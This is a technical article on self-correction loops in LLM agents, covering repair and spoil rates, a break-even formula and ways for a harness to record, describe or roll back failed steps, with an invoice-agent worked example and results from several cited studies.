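In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one new label produced a statistically significant increase. The largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Because these figures use the best of four labels, they are somewhat larger than a label chosen in advance would produce. The two settings without a significant effect are the last two in the table, where the agents already flagged most of the claims. With 30 tasks, even a rise of 17 points, or five tasks, wasn't enough to rule out chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was no longer significant, which left nine settings.

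Repeating the claim doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers put the second copy inside the agent's thoughts, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 23 per cent of the claims, compared with 70 per cent when the copy was in memory. But the baseline was fairly noisy. With the same prompt and the same claims, the model flagged 17 per cent in one batch and 30 per cent in a later one.

For the two largest open models on maths, more flagging did not detectably improve final answers. In the baseline, Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the wrong claims but still got 70 per cent of final answers right, apparently by working them out again without mentioning the error. With the claim in memory, it flagged 87 per cent, but its final accuracy was 57 per cent. With the claim as a tool result, it flagged 3 per cent and its final accuracy was 87 per cent. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant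 for either model. The 95 per cent interval for Llama's change in the memory version runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7, so the test was too small to rule out a serious loss.

Counting explicit flags is therefore a poor way to estimate the repair rate. Flags may still help a person who reads the agent's log and needs to know which steps were wrong. But a harness can relabel a wrong claim only if it already knows which claim to copy. This experiment also relabelled only wrong claims, so it doesn't show whether an agent would start rejecting correct claims under the same labels.

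### The loop formula

Let *a* be the agent's accuracy before a round, *r* its repair rate and *s* its spoil rate. A share *a* of the answers are right, and 1 − *s* of those stay right. A share 1 − *a* are wrong, and the round repairs *r* of those. So

accuracy after the round = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Subtracting *a* gives the change, (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*. The round helps only if this is positive, which means that

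*r* ÷ *s* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one, which is 3 at 75 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent. A more accurate agent has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair, so it needs a much higher ratio of repair rate to spoil rate. Reitich notes that at 95 per cent accuracy, a spoil rate above 1 in 19 (about 5.3 per cent) makes the loop harmful even if it repairs every error.

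If the rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*), where repairs and spoiled answers balance. Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *r* − *s*. The limit is also the break-even point: a loop raises accuracy that starts below it and lowers accuracy that starts above it.

The figures in the next table are invented. They describe the invoice agent with and without last year's invoice in the folder.

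| | *a* | *r* | *s* | *r* ÷ *s* | *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) | After one round | After five rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 0.8200 | 0.851 | 0.857 |
| Distracted | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 1.86 | 0.6245 | 0.575 | 0.556 |

Without the old invoice in the folder, the first round of the loop raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82. With the invoice, it lowers accuracy from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.6245. The distractor lowers accuracy by 15 points on the first answer, nearly 20 after one round and about 30 in the limit, so testing only first answers would underestimate the damage.

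A distractor that appears only during the check can also lower accuracy, and measuring only the first answers would miss the drop. Suppose the agent first answers from a clean folder, then finds the old invoice in another folder while reviewing its work. With the distracted rates, its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.734.

Reitich found that additional text in the prompt can raise the spoil rate. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material from another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100 of them, so the spoil rate rose from 7.8 to 28.0 per cent. The experiment had no neutral filler for comparison, so some of the rise may be due to the longer prompt. It also left out failing programs, which the extra material might have helped to repair.

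#### Applying the formula to measured rates

The next table applies the formula to four of Zhang's results. The break-even accuracy is *r* ÷ (*r* + *s*). All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Spoil rate | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 64.7 | +25.5 |
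| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 86.5 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92.0 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 93.6 | +1.7 |

The two Llama models had the same repair rate, and the larger one had a much lower spoil rate. Revision still lowered the larger model's accuracy, because nearly nine in ten of its first answers were right. Olmo had a lower repair rate than the larger Llama model, but revision raised its accuracy because it spoiled so few right answers.

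*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports separate repair and spoiling rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions, so the same calculation is possible. When the model asked and answered its own checking questions, it repaired 40.8 per cent of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5 per cent of right ones. When it used a method that looks up evidence, it repaired 47.1 per cent and spoiled 4.5 per cent. The break-even accuracies are about 84 per cent for the first method and 91 per cent for the second. If the rates held on easier questions, the first method would start to lower accuracy on tasks that the model already gets right 85 per cent of the time.

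A harness can also have the model revise only some of its answers. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, but Zhang raised it to 86.0 per cent by using a small classifier to decide when to revise, based on signals such as the model's confidence. On the causal reasoning test, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1 per cent, when revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7 per cent. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't show whether the classifiers were tested on questions they hadn't been tuned on.

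### Do the rates stay constant?

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same formula and tested it over five rounds. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict the results of the others. The predictions closely matched the results for various combinations of eight models and eight datasets. Llama3-8B's rates stayed nearly constant, and the model ended up at about the same accuracy wherever the researchers set its starting accuracy, from 0 to 100 per cent. Liu and Meng independently reached the same break-even condition.

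The formula also describes loops that lower accuracy. When the prompt asked "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell over successive rounds towards its limit. A phrase that makes a model reconsider can therefore help on a set of wrong answers, as "Wait" did in Tsui's tests, but lower accuracy on a normal mixture of right and wrong ones.

In the test by Yang and colleagues, the prompt in each round contained only the latest answer, which made constant rates more likely. An agent's transcript usually keeps the earlier attempts too, and accuracy can decline as a model repeatedly refines its work. Questions also differ in difficulty, so if a loop repairs the easy errors first, the remaining ones are harder and the repair rate falls.

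In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly tried to repair failing programs, and 53 per cent of the total improvement came on the first attempt. A failing program was 36 times as likely to be fixed if another of the model's initial programs for the same task had passed. In 38 to 49 per cent of the cases that were never fixed, depending on the prompt, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but struggled with logic errors. Reasoning models kept improving for longer than the others.

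*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to repair because fewer of them are simple slips. Calculation mistakes made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 corrected 68 per cent of its errors over three rounds. DeepSeek corrected 20 per cent in the first round and then stopped improving. If it had corrected 20 per cent of its remaining errors in each round, it would have corrected 49 per cent by the third.

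Rates measured on one mixture of tasks may not apply to another. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, in a test where one model saw another's worked solution. The predictions for new problems were off by 0.8 points on average when the mixture stayed the same, and by 7.1 points when all the problems were of a single level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points. A tester should therefore measure the rates on the agent's real mixture of tasks, and again in each round. The formula then gives the exact change for each round, and the loop should stop when *r* ÷ *s* falls below *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

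### When the agent and its checker make the same mistake

Further rounds won't repair an error if the same distractor misleads both the agent and its checker. Suppose that 20 out of 100 totals are wrong, and that 8 of these include last year's invoice. The checker accepts all 8, but each round repairs half of the other wrong totals. The first round then repairs 6 of the 20, or 30 per cent, as in the clean example above. The second repairs 3 of the remaining 14, or 21 per cent, and the third 1.5 of 11, or 14 per cent. If the loop never spoils a right answer, accuracy can rise to at most 92 per cent, whereas the formula with a constant repair rate predicts 100.

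*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models, in a similar way, systems in which a checker that uses little compute decides which answers to pass on to a stronger model. Over repeated rounds, the errors that the checker can detect shrink towards zero, but the rest remain unless improvements on the detectable errors happen to carry over to them.

Shared mistakes also make repeated approval less informative. If each check independently missed a wrong total 40 per cent of the time, five checks would all miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. If they all miss it because of the same invoice, five checks are no better than one. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues mathematically that when a model's evaluations share a cause of failure, that cause limits how much they can reveal about the answer, however many rounds there are.

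To measure the overlap, the tester can sort the wrong answers by type. For the invoice agent, one group would be totals of 160 and the other all other wrong totals. If the checker flags 60 per cent of the second group but only 10 per cent of the first, the distractor is affecting both stages. The tester should then show the checker the same totals of 160 without the old invoice in the prompt. If it now flags most of them, it can detect the error, but the invoice was preventing it from doing so. A checker based on a different model needs the same test, since the invoice may mislead that model too.

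### What a reliable outside test changes

With a reliable outside test, the harness can accept any answer that passes and ask for a revision only when one fails. The agent then never gets a chance to spoil a right answer, so *s* is zero and any repair rate above zero raises accuracy. After *t* rounds with a constant repair rate, accuracy is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)^*t*.

In the invented distracted example, accuracy with the test would rise from 0.65 to 0.7025 after one round and 0.845 after five, compared with 0.575 after five rounds without it. The whole difference comes from protecting answers that are already right, because the calculation doesn't make the agent any better at repairing its errors.

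Huang and colleagues also tried this with GPT-4, using the answer key to decide which answers to revise. Right answers rose from 191 to 195 out of 200. Because the loop didn't revise right answers, Reitich concludes that GPT-4 repaired four of its nine errors. Yang and colleagues also simulated a perfect test, and accuracy approached 100 per cent, as the formula predicts.

Real tests reject some right answers and pass some wrong ones. If a test rejects 4 per cent of right answers and the agent spoils half of those when it revises them, the spoil rate is 2 per cent instead of zero. If a test passes wrong answers, the agent never tries to repair them. If 35 of 100 totals are wrong and 14 of those pass, accuracy cannot exceed 86 per cent, even if the agent repairs the other 21. The script that adds up every file in the folder makes both kinds of mistake, because it passes wrong totals and rejects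 correct totals of 100.

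## Choosing what the agent sees after a failure

After a failed step, the harness determines what the model reads before it tries again. Suppose the invoice agent has entered 160 in the ledger, and a reliable test then shows that the total includes an invoice from the wrong year. The table lists six things the harness could do next.

| Option | Transcript before the next attempt | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
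| Keep the step | The request, the earlier steps, the entry of 160 and the error message | 160 |
| Annotate it | The same, plus a note that 160 is wrong and still in the ledger | 160 |
| Describe it | The request, the earlier steps and a line such as "one entry failed because the total included an invoice from the wrong year" | 160 |
| Delete it | The request and the earlier steps | 160 |
| Restart | Only the request | 160 |
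| Roll back | The request and the earlier steps | No entry |

Harnesses usually keep the failed step because everything stays in the transcript by default. The options differ in how much the agent can learn from its mistake, how strongly the text of the mistake can influence the next attempt, and whether the transcript matches the ledger. After a deletion or restart, the entry is still in the ledger, but the agent has no record of it.

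### The case for restarting

A failed attempt in the prompt can pull the next one towards a similar error, the effect called contextual drag, so an obvious remedy is to clear the transcript and start again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a formula for what an agent loses by not doing this. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and *p*₁ the chance that a later attempt succeeds with a failed one in the transcript. The chance of success within *K* attempts is

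*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1)].

The agent either succeeds on the first attempt or fails and then succeeds in at least one of the remaining *K* − 1 attempts. Its probability of success has the same formula as a correction loop with a reliable outside test, where *p*₀ is the starting accuracy and *p*₁ is the repair rate.

Yang applies the formula to Verdent, a coding agent tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Verdent solved 76.1 per cent of the tasks on its first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three attempts. With *p*₀ = 0.761, *p*₁ = 0.113 and *K* = 3, the formula gives 0.761 + 0.239 × (1 − 0.887²) = 0.812. If every attempt had the same chance of success as the first, Verdent would have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6 per cent. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to the failed attempts in the transcript, and concludes that Verdent would solve 21 per cent more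 tasks if it cleared its transcript before each retry.

The formula is correct, but these figures don't show that failed attempts caused the gap. Yang chose the value of *p*₁ that makes the formula produce 81.2 per cent, so the close fit was guaranteed. The agent also makes second attempts only at tasks it has already failed, which are probably harder than average. A low *p*₁ could reflect that difficulty, the failed attempt in the transcript, or both.

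Yang also looked at two coding agents that started each retry afresh, without seeing their earlier failures. USEagent solved 33.2 per cent of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5 per cent in five. If every attempt had an independent 33.2 per cent chance of success on every task, five attempts would be expected to solve 86.7 per cent. OpenHands went from 26.8 to 44.1 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent predicted by the same calculation. These gaps of 37.2 and 34.9 points are larger than Verdent's, and failed attempts in the transcript cannot explain them. Yang attributes them to differences in task difficulty.

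That explanation could also account for Verdent's results. If the agent could never solve 18.8 per cent of the tasks and had a 93.7 per cent chance of solving each of the others at every attempt, it would solve 76.1 per cent in one attempt and 81.2 per cent within three, as observed. The failed attempts would have done no harm, so clearing the transcript would not help.

To measure the harm directly, a tester could take tasks that an agent has just failed, reset the world state, and let the agent retry each one both with and without the failed attempt in the transcript, so that the tasks are equally hard in both versions. Yang's paper also gives a rule for dividing a budget of tool calls between longer attempts and more attempts, but the rule's proof minimises an expression that isn't the probability of failure, so testers shouldn't use it.

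The fresh retries raised scores by 16 points for USEagent and 17 for OpenHands. Those scores count a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, so an agent would need a reliable test for success to get the same benefit in practice. The attempts also have to differ. A model that always chooses the most likely next token, and gets the same results from its tools, will repeat the same failed attempt.

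### Describing the failure without quoting it

A harness doesn't have to choose between keeping a failed step and discarding everything about it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied which part of a failed tool call affects the next one. The study's main measure is the corrective gain:

corrective gain = log(probability of the call before it failed) − log(probability of the same call afterwards).

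"Afterwards" means once the transcript contains the call and its error message. A positive gain means seeing the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. If the probability rose from 1 to 20 per cent instead, the gain would be ln 0.01 − ln 0.20, or about −3. The gain is measured in nats, and each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the probability.

Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with 12 tools. Three of them also had to repair Python programs. On both kinds of task, seeing a call fail made every model more likely to repeat it. The failed call's log-probability rose by an average of 17.4 nats in the office. The rise per token was about 1 nat for both kinds of task, which makes each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. Among four possible calls that Gumaan compared, the failed one's share of the probability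 rose from 6 to 54 per cent.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with the neutral reply "Call recorded." The transcript then contains the call but no sign that it failed, so the rise in the call's log-probability measures copying. Any further change with the real error message measures the effect of its meaning. For SmolLM2-1.7B, copying raised the log-probability by 11.67 nats and the error message raised it by another 2.24, which gives a corrective gain of −13.91.

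Copying accounted for 83 per cent of the total effect. In the office setting, the error message made the failed call slightly more likely when it should have made it less likely, perhaps because the message named the tool and its argument again. In program repair, the message made the failed program slightly less likely, but copying had a many times larger effect in the opposite direction.

The next table shows how different ways of recording the failure changed the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with keeping the call and its usual error message. The figures are averages for two of the models.

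| What the transcript contained | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| A shorter error message | −0.3 |
| A longer error message with a hint | −0.2 |
| An instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 |
| An error message that quotes the call | +0.7 |
| The same call failing three times | +4.0 |
| A different wrong call and its error message | −13.7 |
| A description of the failure, without the call | −16.4 |
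| Only a note that an attempt had failed | −18.6 |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Quoting the failed call in the error message, as Python's error reports often do, roughly doubled the chance that the agent would repeat it. Removing the call's text reduced repeats by far the most, whether or not the harness explained what had gone wrong. The wording of the error message therefore mattered much less than whether the agent could still see the failed call and copy it.

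#### When the agent makes its own mistakes

In those measurements, Gumaan had inserted the errors into the calls. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B made its own mistakes while working on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. It always chose the most likely next token. Some versions also had a ban that stopped the model from writing a call that had already failed. The table shows percentages.

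| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the failed call | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Keeps it and adds "do not repeat" | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Describes it | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Deletes it | 33 | 80 | 67 |
| Keeps it and bans repeats | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Describes it and bans repeats | 33 | 7 | 4 |

Deleting the failed call produced the most repetition. The model had written that call because it was the most likely reply to the prompt, and deleting it restored the same prompt. The inserted errors would not have revealed this problem, because the models were unlikely to make those errors themselves. With random sampling, deletion would do less harm, since the model could write something else the second time.

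Less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks. About 18 per cent of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a tool call, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, and no change to the transcript would fix that. The model solved more tasks only when the harness included an instruction not to repeat itself. That gain was four tasks out of 24, which could be due to chance (p is at least 0.125 by the exact McNemar test).

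Preventing an exact repeat of a failed call may not be enough. In one task, the model had to save a converted distance to a file, and it wrote the content as `str(54.6806)`, which the tool couldn't read. With the failed call in the transcript, the model sent the same call five times. When exact repeats were banned, it kept the faulty content and added a useless extra argument containing a piece of the error message. The study counts these as new calls because it treats calls as the same only if their arguments match after sorting. Replacing the failed call with a description didn't help on this task either.

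These results come from models far smaller than those in most working agents. Within each model family, the larger model copied less. Gumaan fitted a line that reaches a gain of zero at 38 billion parameters, but rejects it as a prediction because leaving out a single model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Cheng and colleagues found that larger models can still be drawn towards a failed attempt, but current agents may not copy their failed calls as strongly as these models did.

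### When the world still holds the error

Gumaan's failed calls returned an error, so there was usually nothing outside the transcript to clean up. The invoice agent's mistake is different, because the ledger accepted the wrong total. To study this problem, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent partway through a task and saved both its transcript and the world state. They could then restore exact copies, change one thing in a copy, and let another model continue.

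Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each slot. The researchers saved 319 states in which an agent had put a wrong value in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each state with the same grid but four different versions of the transcript. Recovery is the share of the next three unfinished slots that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished.

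| Version of the transcript | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1 |
| Original with a neutral note | 50.6 |
| Original with a truthful note | 65.8 |
| Rewritten to show the agent entering the right value | 43.7 |

The truthful note identified the wrong entry, gave the right value and included a warning that the wrong one was still in the grid. It raised recovery by 15.2 points over a neutral note of the same length. The rewritten transcript also contained the right value, but presented it as the agent's own completed action, and recovery was 6.4 points lower than with the original transcript. In the invoice example, the rewritten transcript would show that the agent entered 100 while the ledger still contains 160, so the agent would have no obvious reason to return to the ledger.

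Only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the slot that the transcript marks as done, so agents skipping that slot can't explain the whole loss. The other 4.1 points came from slots the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. In contrast, most of the gain from the truthful note, 11.6 points, came from the slot it named.

The experiment shows that replacing an error in the transcript with the right answer can make an agent less accurate when the error remains outside the transcript. It doesn't show how much each difference between the note and the rewrite contributed. Besides the difference in truthfulness, the rewrite hid the original mistake, and the note arrived as a user's message. Models are more likely to flag a wrong claim in a user's message than in their own earlier text.

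The truthful note's benefit depended heavily on including the right answer, which a harness usually doesn't know. In a separate set of runs from the same states, a note that identified the wrong entry without correcting it raised recovery by only 1.6 points over a neutral note (the interval, −1.0 to 4.4, included zero). A note containing only the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original transcript, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A test that reports only "160 is wrong" may therefore do little for the invoice agent, even if the report is reliable.

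#### Messages about writes that did or didn't happen

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the transcript fixed and changed the state of the environment. They used AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had written to a database, in one task from each of 65 task families. The message about that write reported either success or failure, and the database either contained the change or didn't, with each of the four combinations appearing equally often. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task.

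| | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present in the database | 48.8% | 38.5% |

Models did best when the message was true. A false success message lowered performance by 17 points, and a false failure message lowered it by 10. The effect of the message depended on the database in the same direction for all eight models eventually tested, although for GPT-4o mini it was indistinguishable from zero.

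False failure messages led agents to repeat writes that had already succeeded. In tasks where the original write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19 and 11 per cent. An invoice agent could enter the same total twice in this way. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success messages were ordinary confirmations.

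A tool's success message can accurately confirm that a value was stored even when the value is wrong. In the runs that supplied the AgentCE-Bench states, agents announced 1,074 times that they had finished. In 393 of those cases, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had correctly confirmed as stored.

These experiments changed one message or added one note, so they don't measure what happens when a harness summarises or cleans up an entire transcript. They do suggest checking whether a summary keeps the record of known errors. Shortening "entered 160, later found to be wrong" to "entered the total" removes the agent's reason to correct the ledger.

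### Rolling back the world too

Rolling back avoids the mismatch by restoring the transcript and the world to the same earlier point. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that logs the changes it makes to files so that it can reverse them. OpenDev can also hand work to subagents, which start with an empty transcript. A harness with both features could restore the files and pass the retry to a subagent with a short account of what went wrong. However, restoring files doesn't reverse actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

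After a failure, an agent can do better by resuming partway through the task than by starting over. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 83 desktop tasks that EvoCUA-32B, a model that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, had failed. The researchers restored the machine to an earlier point and let the model retry up to five times. For the same number of retries, it solved more tasks when it resumed partway through than when it started over, and the advantage was largest with few retries.

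This was true whether the model resumed just before its mistake, at a point another model had picked, or at a random earlier step. Since even a random step helped, part of the advantage may be that the agent had less work left to do. The experiment shows what rollback could achieve under ideal conditions, because the researchers restored the machine by resetting it and replaying the saved actions. They point out that a harness often can't reset a live website or a user's operating system.

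If the harness can't restore the earlier state, the agent may have to undo its own actions. Bang and colleagues put agents into a wrong state and checked whether they returned to the earlier one. An attempt counted as a success only if the screen matched the earlier state and replaying the rest of a successful run from there completed the task. Agents rarely succeeded without being told to go back, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Telling the agents to restore a particular earlier state raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points, with the largest gains in general-purpose models. Models trained specifically to operate computers gained less, possibly because their training showed them only how to move forward. Training on recovery might help.

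The effect on whole tasks was small and mixed.

| Model | Tasks solved without recovery (%) | Tasks solved with recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9 | 51.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3 | 15.7 |

Each figure averages only two runs, and results vary enough between runs that none of these differences is firm. The pattern is still plausible, because the two models that lost accuracy were also poor at restoring earlier states, and a failed attempt to undo a mistake can leave the computer in a worse state than before.

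What the agent sees during recovery may matter too. In a separate comparison with three runs per version, Qwen3.5-9B solved 39.4 per cent of the tasks without recovery, 44.3 per cent when the recovery prompt contained only the steps up to the point the agent was returning to, and 40.5 per cent when the prompt also contained the later, mistaken steps.

After an incomplete rollback, the agent may act as if the earlier state had been fully restored. In one example, an agent that was changing a font expected to return to an open font menu. Instead, a terminal window covered the document and no menu was open, but the agent scrolled as if it were choosing a font. The harness should therefore check the state after a rollback and show it to the agent, so that the agent doesn't have to rely on the old transcript.

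### Choosing a remedy for the kind of failure

The options so far concern the record of the failure, but a harness can also add help for the next attempt, such as instructions, examples or a restricted list of actions. Adding all of these after every failure would fill the prompt with distractors, since most of the material wouldn't apply. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective method in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*.

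One study ran an agent on practice tasks, identified its most common kind of failure, and kept only the remedies that could address it. The study then chose among those remedies by their success and cost on training tasks, and fixed the choice before the final test. The harness used one diagnosis for a whole family of tasks instead of diagnosing each failure separately.

Agents failed for a different reason in each of the three task families. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they issued commands that were impossible in the current situation, so a program ranked the possible commands and showed the agent the best 12. In AppWorld, agents didn't know the right procedures, so the harness supplied instructions for the apps. On questions about financial reports, agents broke strict formatting rules, so the harness supplied worked examples. The table compares the remedy matched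 to each failure with general advice and with a remedy for a different kind of failure. The figures are percentages of tasks solved or questions answered correctly.

| Tasks | Matching remedy | General advice | Wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| AppWorld | 70.2 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| Financial reports | 94.5 | 80.5 | 37.8 |

The matching remedy did best in all three. On the financial questions, the wrong remedy did no better than the base model with no remedy, which scored 38.0 per cent. The AppWorld differences are less certain, because the matching and wrong remedies differed by only nine tasks out of 168. More of the right material didn't necessarily help, since two worked examples were at least as effective as sixteen on the financial questions.

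Telling the agent only what kind of mistake it tended to make did not help. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the base model solved 39.6 per cent, and with the diagnosis alone it solved 38.8 per cent. Adding the ranked commands and instructions for using them brought success to 90.3 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 35 to 17. The instructions alone lowered success by 0.7 points and the ranked list alone raised it by 3.7, but together they raised it by 49.3. This agrees with the AgentCE-Bench result that pointing out an error adds little unless the agent also gets something it can use to fix it.

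The large gains may not carry over to other agents. The ranking program used rules designed for household tasks, and other kinds of tasks would need different rules. In AppWorld, the harness tried another remedy only after the benchmark's checker rejected the previous attempt. This gave the agent extra attempts and a reliable error signal, which an agent in ordinary use may not have.

### A decision procedure

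The evidence doesn't favour one option for every failure. The harness can choose by asking three questions, in this order.

1. Did the failed step change the world state? The harness should check the files or the database itself, because a request can time out after the change has gone through. If something changed and the harness can reverse it completely, it should roll back the world and the transcript together, then check the result. If it can't, it should keep a record of the change and add a note about what the world contains now. It shouldn't delete the step, restart with no mention of it, or rewrite it as a success.

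2. Will the next attempt be different? If the next prompt is the same as the one that led to the failure, and the model always picks the most likely token, the answer will be the same too. The harness can change the prompt by describing the failure or adding a remedy that fits it. It can also use random sampling or a different model. If the transcript contains several copies of the same failed call, replacing them with one description is worth testing, though the evidence for this comes from very small models.

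3. Does the prompt still contain the diagnosis? The agent needs to know why the attempt failed, as well as any correct results it can reuse. If the harness knows the right value and can verify it, it should include that. If it knows only that something is wrong, a better test is likely to help more than a longer warning. Without one, a fresh attempt is a reasonable choice, as long as the world is clean and a reliable test can recognise a correct answer.

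The invoice agent has changed the ledger, so the harness removes the entry of 160 and confirms that it is gone. In the prompt, it deletes the calculation and the call that made the entry, but keeps the four invoices the agent has read. Deletion alone would restore the prompt that produced the mistake, so the harness also adds a note: "An earlier total included an invoice from the wrong year. The ledger has no entry for this total yet." The note preserves the diagnosis and matches the ledger. If an accountant had already locked the entry, the harness would instead have to tell the agent that the ledger still contains 160 and needs a correction.

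To compare these options on a particular agent, a tester can save the transcript and world state after real failures, then run every option several times from each saved state. The tester should score each run on its final ledger, including any duplicate entries.

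## Filtering the input and training against distractors

Editing the transcript after a failure can't improve the first attempt, which the agent makes with every distractor still in the prompt. Other remedies change what the model reads before that attempt, collect more than one answer, or train the model to cope with distractors. They require anything from one extra sentence in the prompt to several days of computation on dozens of GPUs. Any of them may fail on kinds of distractor its designers didn't test, or make the agent ignore text it needs.

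### Telling the model to ignore distractors

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore irrelevant information. This helped in the original GSM-IC study, but Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, found no consistent improvement on the same kind of problem with LLaMA-2-70B-chat. They also tested trivia questions in which the user adds a tentative opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". Asking for an unbiased answer raised accuracy from 62.8 to 71.7 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent when the prompt contained no opinion. Accuracy was still only 38 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer.

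In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues tried a prompt format designed to help models find facts in a large collection of documents. The format raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 25.0 when the distractors were hard negatives, but lowered it from 34.8 to 32.6 when they were random chats.

A general instruction may not help much because it doesn't include a way to recognise irrelevant text. "Count only invoices with a printed date in this year" would help the invoice agent more, but whoever writes it has to anticipate the problem.

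### Removing irrelevant text before solving

Weston and Sukhbaatar had more success with System 2 Attention, which calls the model twice. In the first call, the model rewrites the prompt, keeping only the question and the text that helps to answer it. In the second, it answers from the rewritten prompt alone. In one GSM-IC problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and then adds 10, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and answered 328. After the first call removed the sentence about Max, the model correctly answered 25.

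With distractors on the problem's topic, the method raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 per cent. On the trivia questions, it reached 80.3 per cent, but only 74.5 per cent when the second call also contained the original prompt. The harness therefore has to discard the original prompt to get the full benefit, and anything the model removed by mistake is lost.

Rewriting a long prompt is also slow, and Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes made mistakes when copying text. They suggest having the model write only the parts to leave out. An agent could list the files to exclude, and the harness could copy the rest.

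Other filters score each piece of text and keep the highest-scoring pieces. Scoring by similarity removes near-duplicates, but it can keep a fact that is new but irrelevant. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026) scores a piece of text by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers. A note about the supplier's new warehouse should score low. But last year's invoice can score high by moving the answer from 100 to 160, so a high score doesn't show that the text is useful without other evidence of which answer is better.

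#### Removing most of the distractors may not be enough

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave open models factual questions with the relevant passage hidden among up to 128,000 tokens of other text. They kept the length fixed and varied the proportion of hard negatives. Accuracy fell steeply as the proportion rose to 10 per cent, then much more slowly. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58 per cent of the total drop in accuracy occurred by the time the proportion reached 10 per cent.

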